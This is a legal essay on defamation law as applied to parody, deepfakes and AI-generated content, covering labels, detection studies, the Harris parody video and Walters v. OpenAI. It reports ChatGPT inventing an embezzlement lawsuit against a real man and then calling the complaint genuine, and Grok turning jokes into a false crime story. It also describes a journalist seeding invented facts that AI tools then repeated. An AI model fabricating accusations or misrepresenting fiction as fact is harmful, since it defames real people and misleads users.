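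All of these courts considered what people would understand the picture to mean about the plaintiff, which is also the question under *Milkovich*. Generative AI doesn't change that question, but it changes who can make such pictures. Bantz had to know how to edit a photograph. Now, according to *Pornographic Deepfakes and Ugly Social Facts*, anyone with a smartphone can use a single photograph to make a realistic image in seconds or a realistic video in half an hour.

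### How much of *Burton* is left

Hand wrote decades before the Supreme Court applied the First Amendment to libel, and the Court rejected his theory for public figures in *Falwell*. A senator in Burton's position could not recover today for ridicule alone, either for libel or for emotional distress. The *Milkovich* rule makes such a claim harder for other plaintiffs too, since nobody took the photograph as fact.

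The law is less clear when someone mocks a private person over a private matter. The reasoning in *Falwell* was mostly about preserving debate on public affairs, and an advertiser who accidentally makes a jockey look obscene is not contributing to any debate. Drechsel (1990), in *The Survival of “End-Run” Theories of Tort Liability After Hustler v. Falwell*, called the decision unclear and limited. He found that it had not dealt decisively with plaintiffs who use other legal theories to avoid the constitutional barriers to a libel suit, and that lower courts had done more to settle the issue without it.

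Even a private plaintiff, though, now has trouble under ordinary defamation law, because a court has to find a false statement before it considers how humiliating the picture was. Burton might at least have proved fault, since Hand thought the publisher should have shown him the photograph before printing it.

Suppose someone posts an AI image of a neighbor with a walrus's body to a neighborhood group. The neighbor might have a claim under *Burton* if the ridicule was more than trivial, but almost certainly not under the modern test, because no one in the group would take the image as a statement of fact about him. Lawyers still cite *Burton* to show that a picture can be libel, but on its own it is weak authority for suing over a picture that no one believed.

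### Sexual deepfakes that viewers know are fake

The scholarly debate over deepfakes and defamation is mostly about sexual deepfakes. *Burton* is important to it as a precedent for finding harm even when viewers don't believe what they see. George argues that a sexual deepfake can be defamatory even if every viewer knows that AI made it. On this account, the word "fake" describes how someone made the video and doesn't change its message about the woman. The makers try hard to make the video realistic and present it as showing how her body looks and how she responds to sex. Viewers then associate her with the conduct on the screen and think less of her.

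George also explains that these videos are not parody because a deepfake is made to look real, while readers of the *Penthouse* story and the Falwell advertisement could see that the text did not match reality. This is persuasive for a video that viewers might believe, because a realistic sex scene has nothing like the levitation in *Pring* to show that the events are invented.

The broader claim, that successful parody defenses have involved unrealistic and usually impossible events, is less convincing. One of George's own examples is *Walko v. Kean College* (1988), in which a college newspaper ran a mock advertisement offering an administrator for "good telephone sex." The offer was possible, but the court ruled against the administrator because no reasonable person would have taken the advertisement as factual. Viewers can also recognize from context that a deepfake isn't factual.

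A more serious problem with the argument about known fakes is that a viewer can associate a woman with a video without believing what it shows. Someone who knows that software generated the body in the video has learned nothing about the real woman's body or preferences. He may still look at her differently, and that is a real injury, but defamation law requires that he could reasonably have taken the video as stating a fact.

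Some of the evidence doesn't show whether people believed the fake. After a deepfake of the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub spread in 2018, strangers wrote to ask what she charged for sex. They may have believed the video, or they may have been harassing her, so their messages don't show that a known fake makes a factual claim. A better example is the woman whose employer fired her after seeing a deepfake, even though the content was fake. *Pornographic Deepfakes and Ugly Social Facts* points out that, under the *Restatement*, it doesn't matter whether the person who caused a financial loss believed the defamation or just wanted to avoid someone with a damaged reputation. But this rule only determines which losses count as damages once a plaintiff has proved a defamatory statement.

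*Tharpe* is a better precedent for George than *Burton* is. The photographs in *Tharpe* were crude, and George treats them as undoubtedly fake, yet the plaintiff had a defamation claim, probably because of the words that went with them. People can recognize a pasted-together picture and still believe the message beside it, just as they can believe a reenactment. An admitted deepfake posted with "she really does this, ask anyone at the firm" could therefore defame a woman. Calling a picture fake does not settle whether the post is defamatory, though it can matter much more than George allows.

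Both articles also say that a deepfake's creator always has actual malice because he knows that he made it up. Under the Texas Supreme Court's approach in *Isaacks*, he would also have to know, or recklessly disregard, that viewers could reasonably take it as fact. A student who sends an unexplained, realistic video around a school would have trouble denying such knowledge or recklessness. Someone who posts on a site devoted to fakes has a better argument. If another user reposts the video elsewhere as real, the plaintiff may have a stronger case against that user.

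Other scholars think defamation is the wrong tool. George quotes Jessica Ice, who wrote in 2019 that any indication that a video is fake gives its maker an easy defense. Matthew Kugler and Carly Pace reached much the same conclusion in 2021. They are right when viewers see a clear notice, but the notice can be lost when the video is shared. *Pornographic Deepfakes and Ugly Social Facts* describes a hypothetical creator who texts a video to friends and tells them it is fake, and a friend who uploads it without saying so, which turns it into a false statement of fact.

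Aasha Shaik raised a different objection in 2021, which George also discusses. Shaik argued that defamation misses the actual wrong, which is the violation of consent. A claim that rests on lost reputation also seems to accept that a woman should be ashamed of sex. This is a good reason to have other laws, but not to deny a defamation claim to a woman whose classmates believed the video, because she has lost her reputation whether or not they were right to judge her.

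### What viewers think and what they should think

The defense can also use Shaik's point, even when everybody believed the video. Some judges ask only whether the community would think less of the plaintiff if the statement were true, while others also ask whether it *should*. Because posing nude is not wrongful, a judge who asks the second question might decide that a false claim that someone did so cannot be defamatory.

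Courts have reasoned this way in other cases. In *Albright v. Morton* (2004), a federal court in Massachusetts held that falsely calling someone gay is not defamatory per se, because it did not want to legitimize prejudice. The fitness instructor Richard Simmons sued the *National Enquirer* over a false story that he had undergone "shocking sex swap surgery." In 2017 the Los Angeles court hearing his case acknowledged that many people view being transgender negatively, but declined to "validate those prejudices by legally recognizing them."

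*Pornographic Deepfakes and Ugly Social Facts* argues that this approach erases real harm and rewards the person who caused it. A man could make a deepfake to shame a woman, cost her a job with it, and then argue in court that no decent person would think less of her. The note also disputes the premise that awarding damages endorses the prejudice. Several courts have awarded damages while expressly saying that they did not share the community's view.

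The alternative also has an ugly history. In 1888 the Louisiana Supreme Court upheld a defamation judgment against a man who had identified the plaintiff as Black, treating local racism as a fact it had to deal with. But that history helps the maker of a deepfake little. Modern refusals to find a statement defamatory mostly involve race, sexual orientation or gender identity, where judges could rely on policies against discrimination. Appearing in pornography is something a person does, and courts have regularly found false claims about it defamatory, as in *Kiesau* and *Tharpe*.

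*Albright* also left room for a plaintiff who could show actual harm. That would be hard for deepfake victims to do, because an employer who finds a video online rarely tells the applicant why she did not get the job. Participants in Kugler and Pace's study expected that appearing in a sexual deepfake would hurt a person's reputation and job prospects. The study did not measure actual hiring decisions, but these predictions fit what victims report.

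### How well people detect AI-made media

Experiments show how much skill at spotting fakes it is fair to expect from a reasonable viewer, although courts do not decide these cases by counting how many people were fooled.

*Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, a 2024 review by Alexander Diel and colleagues, combined the results of 56 papers with 86,155 participants. People were right about 56 percent of the time overall, with averages of 53 percent for images, 57 percent for video and 62 percent for audio. None of these results was clearly above chance. The errors include real material judged fake as well as fakes judged real, so the scores do not mean that people believed nearly half of the fakes.

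People did somewhat better in a larger single study, *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (2025), by Thomas Roca and colleagues. It used an online game that showed players a random mix of real and AI-made pictures. More than 12,500 people made about 287,000 judgments and got 62 percent right. They did best on portraits and worse on landscapes. That is slightly good news for people shown in fake images, although a generated picture of a mayor in a parking garage is partly a portrait and partly a scene, so the advantage may be smaller there.

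*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, a 2025 study by Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid, found that listeners judged a clone and its real counterpart to be the same person about 80 percent of the time. They correctly identified a cloned voice as AI-generated only about 60 percent of the time. A defamation plaintiff must show that the statement identifies them, and the first result suggests that a cloned voice can do this without a name. The second suggests that listeners often won't notice that a voice is cloned.

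In the most relevant study, *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (2024), Matthew Groh and colleagues ran five experiments in which 2,215 people tried to tell real political speeches from fabricated ones. Participants did better with sound and video than with a transcript alone, and they relied more on how a politician spoke than on what the politician said. Fakes with AI-generated voices were harder to detect than the same fakes with a voice actor.

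This is awkward for the legal test, because judges expect a reasonable person to notice that the content is absurd, and these participants were mostly paying attention to the delivery. AI models have become better at delivery since the researchers collected their material, so people would probably do worse now. A satirist who relies on a slight oddity in the voice to give away the joke is taking a bad risk. The clue should be something that a viewer would notice even if the imitation were perfect.

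Most of this research tests whether people can tell real material from fake, and the participants usually knew that some of it was fake. A person scrolling through a feed is less suspicious, but she may know who posted the clip and what else that account has posted. A viewer who fails to spot a fake may still not believe the event happened, because she knows the politician shown would never say such a thing. The results show that courts should not expect viewers to find technical flaws, but they are much weaker evidence of whether a particular joke would mislead anyone.

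### How often people take satire for news

The evidence on satire is thinner and older. *Too many people think satirical news is real*, a 2019 article by R. Kelly Garrett, Robert Bond and Shannon Poulsen, describes surveys that asked more than 800 Americans every two weeks whether widely shared false political stories were true. Twenty-three of the 120 falsehoods came from *The Babylon Bee*, a conservative satire site, and at least 15 percent of Republicans confidently believed eight of those. Democrats were more often fooled by *The Onion*, and nearly one in eight Democrats was certain that Kellyanne Conway, an adviser to President Trump, had questioned the value of the rule of law.

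Survey respondents answered questions about the claims without seeing the original articles, so the results don't show how readers of *The Onion* understand its articles. They are better evidence of what happens when a joke circulates without its source, as is common online. The survey also counted only people who were certain, and others may have half-believed the story.

People watching the same unaltered clip can all recognize it as comedy and still disagree about whether the speaker means what he says. In *The Irony of Satire* (2009), Heather LaMarre, Kristen Landreville and Michael Beam studied how 332 people understood Stephen Colbert, a comedian who then played a conservative television pundit. Liberals and conservatives found him about equally funny, but conservatives were more likely to think that he only pretended to be joking and meant what he said.

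A deepfake in which a politician "admits" what opponents already suspect is likely to divide viewers in the same way, with supporters finding the confession ridiculous and some opponents finding it plausible. Because the reasonable viewer is assumed to be nonpartisan, a judge has to decide whether the confession is absurd in itself or only to people who like the politician.

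## Weighing labels and what happens when they are lost

A creator who worries that some viewers will believe a fake confession can add a label, though its effect depends on the wording. "Made with AI" gives a viewer a reason to doubt that a camera recorded the scene, but she could still believe that the mayor took the money, because people also illustrate true stories with generated pictures. "Parody" signals that the creator is joking and does not vouch for the event. A notice such as "AI parody, this never happened" covers both the recording and the event. In *Byrd*, a caption admitting the doctoring was enough.

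### Where a label can sit

Labels printed across the picture usually last longest because they survive downloads, screen recordings and reposts, although someone can crop or blur them. A caption is not part of the file, so it disappears when someone saves the video and uploads it again. An account name such as "Not the Mayor's Office" tells followers that the post is parody, and it usually stays attached when other users share the post through the platform's own button, but it is lost when someone copies the file.

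Some labels are invisible to viewers. According to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters*, OpenAI has adopted two of them, C2PA and SynthID, for its generated images. C2PA is a standard for attaching a signed record of a file's origin, and SynthID is a watermark hidden in the image itself. Chatbot text has no equivalent. These marks don't change what a viewer understands unless a platform detects them and displays a notice. They may still help the depicted person prove in court that the picture is fake, but that proof doesn't show how the post looked to the people who saw it.

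### Why courts neither require a label nor stop at one

US courts treat a label as part of the context. The *Dallas Observer* and *Esquire* both won although their articles were unlabeled when first published. The Falwell advertisement had a label in small print, but the Supreme Court relied on the jury's finding about the ad as a whole. A rule requiring labels would most harm deadpan satire, for the reason *The Onion* gave in Novak's case. A federal court blocked a California law that required creators to label election parodies.

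A label may not be enough either, because what a publication calls itself does not decide what readers understand. The court made this point in *Pring*, and the Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to opinions in *Milkovich*, observing that "In my opinion Jones is a liar" can do as much damage as "Jones is a liar." The same is true of "Parody: Jones took $10,000 from the paving company" if nothing else in the post is a joke. Viewers also have to be able to notice the label. Pale type is easy to miss, and someone who stops watching a video after five seconds won't see a label that appears only in the last second. A creator can also cancel a label with the words around it, for example by writing "parody, but you know it's true."

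A label added a day late does not change what readers understood on the first day, though it can limit further harm and show good faith, as the *Observer*'s did. Removing a clue that a work is parody can count against its creator, as it did against Novak.

### The Harris video and its repost

On July 26, 2024, Christopher Kohls, who posts political videos as "Mr Reagan," published an altered version of Kamala Harris's first presidential campaign ad. In it, an AI-generated copy of her voice calls her "the ultimate diversity hire" and describes her and President Biden as "deep state puppets." Kohls titled his posts "Kamala Harris Campaign Ad PARODY." He had roughly 80,000 followers on X and 360,000 subscribers on YouTube, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a ruling by the US District Court for the Eastern District of California in his challenge to the California law. ABC10 reported that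 YouTube also labeled the video as altered or synthetic. But the advocacy group Public Citizen noted in its *Letter to Elon Musk and X* that the word "parody" appeared only in the accompanying text, not in the video itself.

That evening Elon Musk, who owns X, shared the video there with his 190 million followers, with the caption "This is amazing" and a laughing emoji. The post had more than 123 million views within three days, Swenson (2024) reported in *Elon Musk shares video with AI-generated voice of Kamala Harris*. When California's governor wrote that such a post should be illegal, Musk replied that "Parody is legal in America," according to Axios' *Deepfakes' parody loophole*.

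Both posts used the same footage, but each was a separate publication with its own audience and surrounding words, so a court hearing a defamation claim would apply the reasonable-reader test to each. Kohls's version is an easy case because its title announces a parody and his regular viewers knew he makes parodies. Musk's viewers had only the emoji and the content of the ad to judge by.

The video's content might have been enough to show that it was parody. Kohls argued that it was obviously parody with or without a label, according to ABC News' *A parody ad shared by Elon Musk clones Kamala Harris' voice*. Indicator's *Faked Up 11*, a newsletter about online deception, also doubted that anyone whom a warning label would affect believed Harris had called Biden a deep state puppet. Candidates do not pay for ads that insult themselves, and neither "diversity hire" nor "deep state puppet" is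 a charge that anyone could check.

A harder question is whether the clip falsely claimed that Harris had said these things. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), the Supreme Court recognized that an invented quotation can injure the person quoted because the words appear to be her own. If the cloned voice had calmly admitted to taking money from a named donor, Kohls could still have pointed to the clip's title in his defense, but Musk would have had little to point to besides a laughing emoji.

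Kohls's label would not automatically protect Musk, because someone who repeats a defamatory statement can also be liable for it. The Texas Lawbook quotes the Delaware high court's version of this rule, under which good faith and honest mistake only reduce the damages. The rule is now less strict because the Constitution requires a plaintiff to prove that the person who repeated the statement was at fault. Section 230 may also protect a user who merely passes on someone else's post, but it does not affect what the post means.

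Musk later clarified that the video was a joke, but that could not change what people had understood over the weekend. In a lawsuit, the clarification and his reply to the governor would have helped both sides, because they suggest both that he knew the ad was fake and that he thought viewers would get the joke. Harris would have had to prove actual malice, which under the Texas approach depends on how Musk expected viewers to take the video.

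A repost can also add context. A news site that embeds the clip under the headline "This Harris ad is fake" gives a clearer warning than Kohls did.

### When a machine drops the context

Musk chose his own caption, but AI search tools can drop a label without anyone deciding to remove it. The SCP Foundation is a collaborative horror-fiction project whose website clearly identifies its monsters as fictional. According to The Next Web (2026), Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, repeatedly presented them as real. One summary described a human head that scuttles along the seabed like a crab. Another, about a fictional toaster that makes people refer to it in the first person, was itself written in the first person.

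Some jokes rely on a cue that a summary is unlikely to carry over. Ben Black, who runs a Welsh community news site, publishes a fake story every April Fools' Day, and the date is part of the joke. The BBC article *'Google AI presented my April Fools' story as real news'* is about his 2020 story. GeekWire reported that in 2024 a story from The Needling, a satirical site in Seattle, turned up in AI Overviews for a few days. The story said Mount Rainier would not erupt in readers' lifetimes, "with Possible Exception of Very End."

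The best-documented case of a false criminal accusation involves Klay Thompson, a basketball player then with the Golden State Warriors. After he had a bad game in Sacramento in April 2024, X users joked that he was "shooting bricks," slang for missing badly. Grok, X's chatbot, turned these posts into a trending story that Thompson was under investigation for vandalizing homes with bricks. The story briefly ranked fifth on X's trending list, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1183*. It read like a police report, describing shattered windows and shaken residents and noting that Thompson had not yet commented. The Decoder (2024) described a similar Grok story based on jokes that New York's mayor had sent police officers to "shoot" an earthquake.

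The basketball posts needed no label because fans knew the slang and had seen the game. Grok's story lacked that context and accused a real person of a specific crime that anyone could check. Someone who doesn't follow basketball would not have seen a joke in it, so a reasonable reader is much more likely to take it as fact than the fans' posts. Small print below the story warned that Grok "can make mistakes," but this general disclaimer from the developer gave readers no particular reason to doubt the accusation. Basketball fans responded with sarcastic posts mocking Grok, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. Thompson would still have had to prove actual malice, and it is unclear whose knowledge would count when software wrote the story.

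These errors are also easy to cause on purpose. eDiscovery Today's *He Set Out to Fool the AI Models. He Succeeded* (2026) describes how Thomas Germain, a BBC journalist, spent 20 minutes writing an invented article about tech reporters who compete at eating hot dogs. ChatGPT and Google's AI tools then presented his talent as fact. Germain was writing about himself and nobody was hurt, but if he had falsely accused a rival of bribing the judges, AI answers repeating the claim could have been defamatory.

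Chatbots can also wrongly identify a fake made elsewhere as real. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organization, asked several models about circulating claims and counted 39 major errors in five months of 2026. In one, an AI-generated video showed the politician Keir Starmer answering criticism of the government, and Grok described it as real. Google objected that the test used out-of-date models through a developer channel, and that its Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims. OpenAI also said that the test didn't reflect the ordinary ChatGPT experience. The count is therefore a poor measure of how often ordinary users get wrong answers. But a careful viewer might ask a chatbot about an ambiguous clip, and a wrong answer would leave her more confident in the fake.

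### What labels change in viewers' minds

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that labels help, but that many people still hold the content of a labeled fake against the person in it. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) ran the experiment closest to a defamation case, in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. They made a deepfake in which John Carter, a fictional local official, seems to admit on a hidden camera that he took a bribe. Some viewers first read a warning that this video was a deepfake, some read a general reminder that deepfakes exist, and some got no warning. A control group watched a version in which bar noise covered the incriminating words.

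In the second experiment, with 275 people, 86.5 percent of those who saw the deepfake without a warning judged Carter guilty because of the video. The general reminder reduced this to 62.5 percent and the specific warning to 47.1 percent, compared with 10.4 percent in the control group. In an earlier experiment, of the 52 people who read the specific warning and agreed that the video was fake, 28 still relied on it to conclude that he was guilty. Viewers who had read the warning also rated him less suitable for public office than the control group did.

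The groups were small, and only 34 people saw the deepfake with the specific warning. Carter was fictional, and participants knew almost nothing about him except what the video showed. Some may have answered as they would about a character in a film. People judging a real mayor could also consider her record and her denial.

The wording of the warning may explain part of the result. It identified the video as a deepfake but did not mention whether Carter had taken a bribe, so a viewer could treat the clip as a reenactment. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) used a stronger warning in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, adding that the content was "likely to be false." Their deepfake showed a supposed witness accusing a fictional politician of a hit-and-run. In two experiments with 1,250 people each, the warning lowered ratings of the politician's guilt,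 but viewers who had read it still rated him guiltier than people who never saw the video. Unclear wording therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Clark and Lewandowsky also worked on this study, so a test by an independent team would be useful.

Both teams showed the warning on its own, before the video. Spearing and colleagues kept it on the screen for at least five seconds and noted that real labels are often easier to miss. A small tag on a phone would probably have less effect.

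A clear label still has some legal value despite these findings. A judge would probably consider a viewer unreasonable if they accepted that a scene was invented and blamed the mayor anyway. But the findings are a good reason for courts not to treat the words "AI-generated" as enough to defeat a defamation claim, especially when the rest of the post invites people to believe the accusation.

Labels also affect how people see other material. In the Carter experiment, a false deepfake warning on genuine footage cut the share of viewers who relied on the footage to find the accused guilty from 89.7 to 65.8 percent. Such a warning would help an official caught on a real recording. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports a similar loss of trust when researchers labeled an article as AI-generated for half of a British sample, but only limited other effects.

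Unlabeled items can seem more credible when the items around them are labeled. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reviews research on this "implied truth effect," which persists even after people are told how the labeling works. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites a related experiment in which labels on AI-generated images made people more receptive to false claims illustrated with human-made images. A satirist who labels nine videos and forgets the tenth may therefore be worse off than one who never labels anything, because followers have learned to expect a label on the jokes. A plaintiff could use the satirist's labeling habit as evidence of how reasonable followers understood the tenth video.

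### One clip in five versions

Suppose a local comedian with 3,000 followers posts a 20-second AI-generated clip of Ruth Calder, an invented mayor who has never taken a bribe. In the clip, she stands in a parking garage and takes cash from a man in a paving company's jacket. Every version of the clip identifies her and reaches other people. If viewers believe it, it accuses her of a crime, a checkable claim that would hurt her reputation. Because she is a public official, she must also prove actual malice. The remaining question is how a reasonable viewer would understand each version.

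In a cartoon version, Calder has a pig's snout and coins fall out of her sleeves. Nobody would mistake it for a recording, and most viewers would take it as the comedian's low opinion of her. The cartoon becomes risky if it includes details that point to an actual transaction, such as a real contractor's name and the date the council awarded the contract.

A realistic but absurd version looks like security footage until Calder climbs into the envelope and mails herself to Bermuda. Under the majority's reasoning in *Pring*, the impossible ending shows that the scene is invented. The dissenting judge might have answered that the bribe is still possible. The comedian would be safer if the bribe itself were absurd, such as a payment in live geese. People who scroll away after five seconds would then be less likely to be misled, although a court would expect a reasonable viewer to watch all twenty.

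Calder could most easily win a suit over the realistic, plausible version without a label. Nothing in the scene is a joke, so the comedian would have to rely on the account's history or on facts the audience already knew. Actual malice could then depend on the prompt. "Make it look like leaked security footage" would be strong evidence that he knew people could take the scene as real. If every earlier post on the account were an obvious sketch about Calder, the comedian could argue that he expected followers to see this one the same way.

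If the comedian added a strip along the bottom of the same clip that read "PARODY: made with AI, never happened" for all 20 seconds, Calder would probably lose. Some viewers would still think less of her, but a reasonable viewer would understand from the strip that the bribe is invented. Her case would improve if the strip read only "made with AI" and the caption asked what else she does after council meetings.

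Finally, another user crops off the strip and posts the clip with the words "Look what our mayor does at night." The new audience sees the plausible version without a label and with a caption that presents it as real. If the reposter cropped the clip himself, he had read the notice and removed it, which is very strong evidence of actual malice. If he found the cropped copy and believed it, Calder would probably lose against him, though a private plaintiff might still prove negligence. The comedian's position hardly changes, because the common law can hold an original publisher responsible for repetition he should have expected only if his own version was defamatory. The comedian could still have made the cropping harder by running the label across the middle of the picture.

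The figures below, including the shares of viewers who believe the bribe happened, are invented. They illustrate why audience size affects damages but not the test.

| Version | Viewers | Share who believe it | People who believe it | Would a reasonable viewer take it as fact? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled original | 3,000 | 20% | 600 | Probably not |
| Labeled original, if it goes viral | 600,000 | 20% | 120,000 | Probably not |
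| Cropped repost | 600,000 | 60% | 360,000 | Yes |
| Unlabeled clip emailed to Calder's donors | 12 | 50% | 6 | Yes |

If the labeled original goes viral, Calder probably recovers nothing, even though 120,000 people wrongly believe she is corrupt. The emailed clip misleads only six people but can still be defamatory. The number of viewers becomes important once she has proved the rest of her claim, because a jury deciding on compensation can consider how far the accusation spread and who heard it. Six donors who stop supporting her campaign may harm her more than thousands of strangers in other states who believe the accusation.

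## When a chatbot states a falsehood and the developer points to its disclaimer

A developer's disclaimer covers everything a chatbot produces, true or false, so users learn from it only that some answers may be wrong. Viewers learn more from a comedian's label on a clip, because it applies to that clip alone and means that the events shown never happened. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia judge nevertheless gave a disclaimer some of the effect of a parody label. She applied a test from earlier cases, one about a story involving a Miss Wyoming and levitation and another about a professional wrestler.

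### The lawsuit that ChatGPT invented

In 2023 Frederick Riehl edited AmmoLand.com, a gun-rights news site, and sat on the board of the Second Amendment Foundation. On May 3, the foundation sued Washington State's attorney general, Robert Ferguson, over his office's investigation of the group. Riehl had the press release and the complaint, and he wanted ChatGPT to summarize the case. When he pasted in sections of the complaint, ChatGPT summarized them accurately. He then started a new chat, pasted a link to the complaint, and asked for a list of the accusations against the defendant.

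The version of ChatGPT Riehl was using could not open links. It first replied with a message to that effect, according to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024). Riehl pasted the link again with no other words. This time ChatGPT summarized a lawsuit about embezzlement by the foundation's treasurer and chief financial officer, without giving a name. He asked whether ChatGPT could read the document and pasted the link once more. ChatGPT answered yes and named the defendant as Mark Walters.

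Walters hosts two nationally syndicated radio shows about gun rights, and he and Riehl had been friends for more than a decade. Walters had never been the foundation's treasurer, and nobody there had sued him. ChatGPT then generated a whole complaint, *Gottlieb v. Walters*, in which the foundation's founder, Alan Gottlieb, accused Walters of spending its money on himself and manipulating bank statements to hide it. Riehl looked up the case number and found that it belonged to an unrelated case.

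Riehl then called Gottlieb, who confirmed that the story was "completely made up." When Riehl challenged ChatGPT about it, the output still included the claim that the document "appears to be a genuine legal complaint." Riehl published nothing. The next day he and Walters entered the same prompts and could not get the same result. Walters sued OpenAI a month later.

The two sides disagreed about what Riehl had believed. OpenAI cited his testimony that he knew at once the summary was wrong, knew Walters had no role in the foundation's finances, and had received "flat-out fictional" answers from ChatGPT before. Walters (2025), in *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, cited other parts of the same deposition, in which Riehl called the output "very convincing" and said he was "clearly suspecting Mark Walters." His business partner thought the story could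 be true and suggested calling Gottlieb.

Riehl knew that the output did not describe the complaint he had, but he wondered for a while whether ChatGPT had found a different lawsuit in nonpublic files. OpenAI replied that no reasonable user would have drawn that conclusion after asking about the attorney general's case.

### Why Walters lost

OpenAI had warned Riehl at sign-up that ChatGPT's answers could be wrong, and in its terms of use, which he had accepted twice, it advised users to check the output. A line under the text box read "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts." During the chat, he also received two warnings that applied to this request in particular, first that ChatGPT could not open links and later that its knowledge stopped in September 2021, well before the foundation filed its suit.

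On May 19, 2025, Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's case summary, *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C*, she decided that the output had no defamatory meaning because someone who knew what Riehl knew could not reasonably have taken it as fact. She relied on the general disclaimers, the two specific warnings and Riehl's admission that he knew the output was false.

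Cason also found that Walters had not shown fault. In Georgia, negligence in defamation depends on what a reasonable publisher with the profession's usual skill would have done, and Walters offered no evidence of that standard. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors, and Walters did not rebut him. Walters argued instead that OpenAI was negligent to release a chatbot it knew would invent things. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes Cason's answer that under this rule a developer could not operate a language model at all, "no matter the care it took to reduce the risk of errors." That would be strict liability, or liability without fault, which *Gertz* also rules out. Because Walters was a public figure at least on gun rights, he also needed to prove actual malice.

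Finally, Cason found no damages. Walters testified that he was not claiming any harm, and he had told friends about the "massive publicity" the case was bringing him. He had never asked OpenAI for a retraction, which Georgia requires before a plaintiff can recover punitive damages.

Each of these grounds was enough to end the case, so the ruling did not depend on the disclaimers. It also came from a trial court, so other judges do not have to follow it. Eric Goldman's blog concluded that such a weak case offers only limited guidance, but added that suits over hallucinations are pointless if disclaimers like these defeat liability. The blog also criticized measuring OpenAI against its industry, because OpenAI, as the biggest company in the field, more or less sets the standard and will probably always meet it.

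### How a wrestling insult became a precedent for chatbots

OpenAI's first argument came from the law of satire and fiction. Its lawyers took the test for defamatory meaning from *Bollea v. World Championship Wrestling*, a 2005 Georgia decision, and explained it by quoting *Pring*, the *Penthouse* case.

At a pay-per-view event in July 2000, the opponent of Terry Bollea, the wrestler known as Hulk Hogan, lay down in the ring, as they had agreed beforehand, so that Hogan would win by default. Vince Russo, the company's creative director, also played a manager on the show. He came out afterward, called Hogan a "god damn politician," and promised that fans would never see him again. Bollea acknowledged that the two characters were supposed to hate each other and that insults were part of the act. He complained that, for the first time, nobody had cleared the speech with him.

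FindLaw's *Bollea v. World Championship Wrestling, Inc. et al* gives the appeals court's reasons for rejecting Bollea's defamation claim, though his contract claim survived. Wrestling is entertainment with fictional characters, Russo spoke in character to advance the story, and he mentioned only the character Hogan. The court concluded that nobody could reasonably understand the speech as stating facts about the real man. It also found no actual malice, because a performer who says something untrue in a fictional setting does not think he is stating a fact.

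OpenAI was entitled to use the test from these cases, which applies to insults, novels and news reports as well as jokes. But the defendants in *Pring* and *Bollea* won for reasons that don't apply to ChatGPT. The story in *Pring* described levitation, which is impossible, and Russo's remarks about Hogan in *Bollea* were made to wrestling fans, who watch characters perform. Riehl had asked ChatGPT for information, not a story, and the false complaint it produced against Walters described an ordinary crime in the usual language of a lawsuit, with real names and a case number and nothing exaggerated or absurd.

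The wording of the warning matters too. "This is fiction" means that the speaker is not claiming the events happened, whereas "This may be inaccurate" makes sense only if the speaker is trying to be accurate and might fail. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Technology Law and Policy Clinic* (Musser, Wang and Karr, 2024), filed in the case in support of neither side, quotes a passage in which Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar, makes a similar distinction. Volokh accepts that a notice describing something as fiction or parody may well defeat a defamation claim, but he denies that a newspaper could accuse John Smith of child molesting and escape liability with a front-page warning that it sometimes publishes inaccurate information.

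In Georgia, labeling a book fiction does not rule out a defamation claim. In 2008 the state's Court of Appeals let a jury decide whether a novel had defamed a woman who closely resembled one of its characters, as Loeb & Loeb's *Smith et al v. Stewart* (2008) explains. Walters relied on that decision. If a novel's label still leaves a question for the jury, it is hard to see why a chatbot's disclaimer should give more protection to a product that people use for research.

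The most doubtful part of Cason's reasoning is her statement that a user like Riehl would not have believed the output "without attempting to verify it." People verify claims that might be true. Readers had no reason to ask the Miss America pageant whether Charlene levitated, but Riehl called Gottlieb because he had read an accusation against a friend and wanted to know whether it was right. A reader who checks a claim is treating it as a statement of fact, even if she doubts it. A judge deciding a motion like OpenAI's must also view the facts in the other side's favor, yet Cason seems to have given little weight to Riehl's testimony that he suspected Walters.

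The result is easier to defend as a ruling about one unusually well-informed reader. Riehl had the real complaint, knew that Walters had never run the foundation's finances, and had just seen a message that ChatGPT could not open the link. Someone who had asked "Who is Mark Walters?" and received the same accusation would have known none of this.

### The neighborhood gossip

OpenAI also cited cases in which cautious wording had defeated a defamation claim. Walters found that the caution in each case was part of the statement itself. One defendant had said that an audit "should prove" fraud, and another had advised people to be careful in dealing with a company. The accusation against Walters had no such hedge.

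In his best-known argument, he called ChatGPT "the high-tech equivalent of the neighborhood gossip," who says she doesn't know whether a story is true and then tells it anyway. If adding many disclaimers were enough to avoid liability, he argued, libel law would be very different. The law has long held people responsible for rumors they repeat, and in *Milkovich* the Supreme Court held that adding "in my opinion" does not excuse an accusation.

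OpenAI argued that its warnings were better than a gossip's. In a reply quoted in Johnson (2025), *ChatGPT Output Can't Be Defamation, OpenAI Tells Ga. Court*, its lawyers wrote that the warnings "were repeated, prominent, clear, and specific" and that the output had not presented the accusation as actual fact. That description of the warnings is fair for the messages about links and the knowledge cutoff, but not for the line under the text box, which was the same whatever Riehl asked. A gossip attaches her doubt to a particular rumor, so a listener knows what to be careful about.

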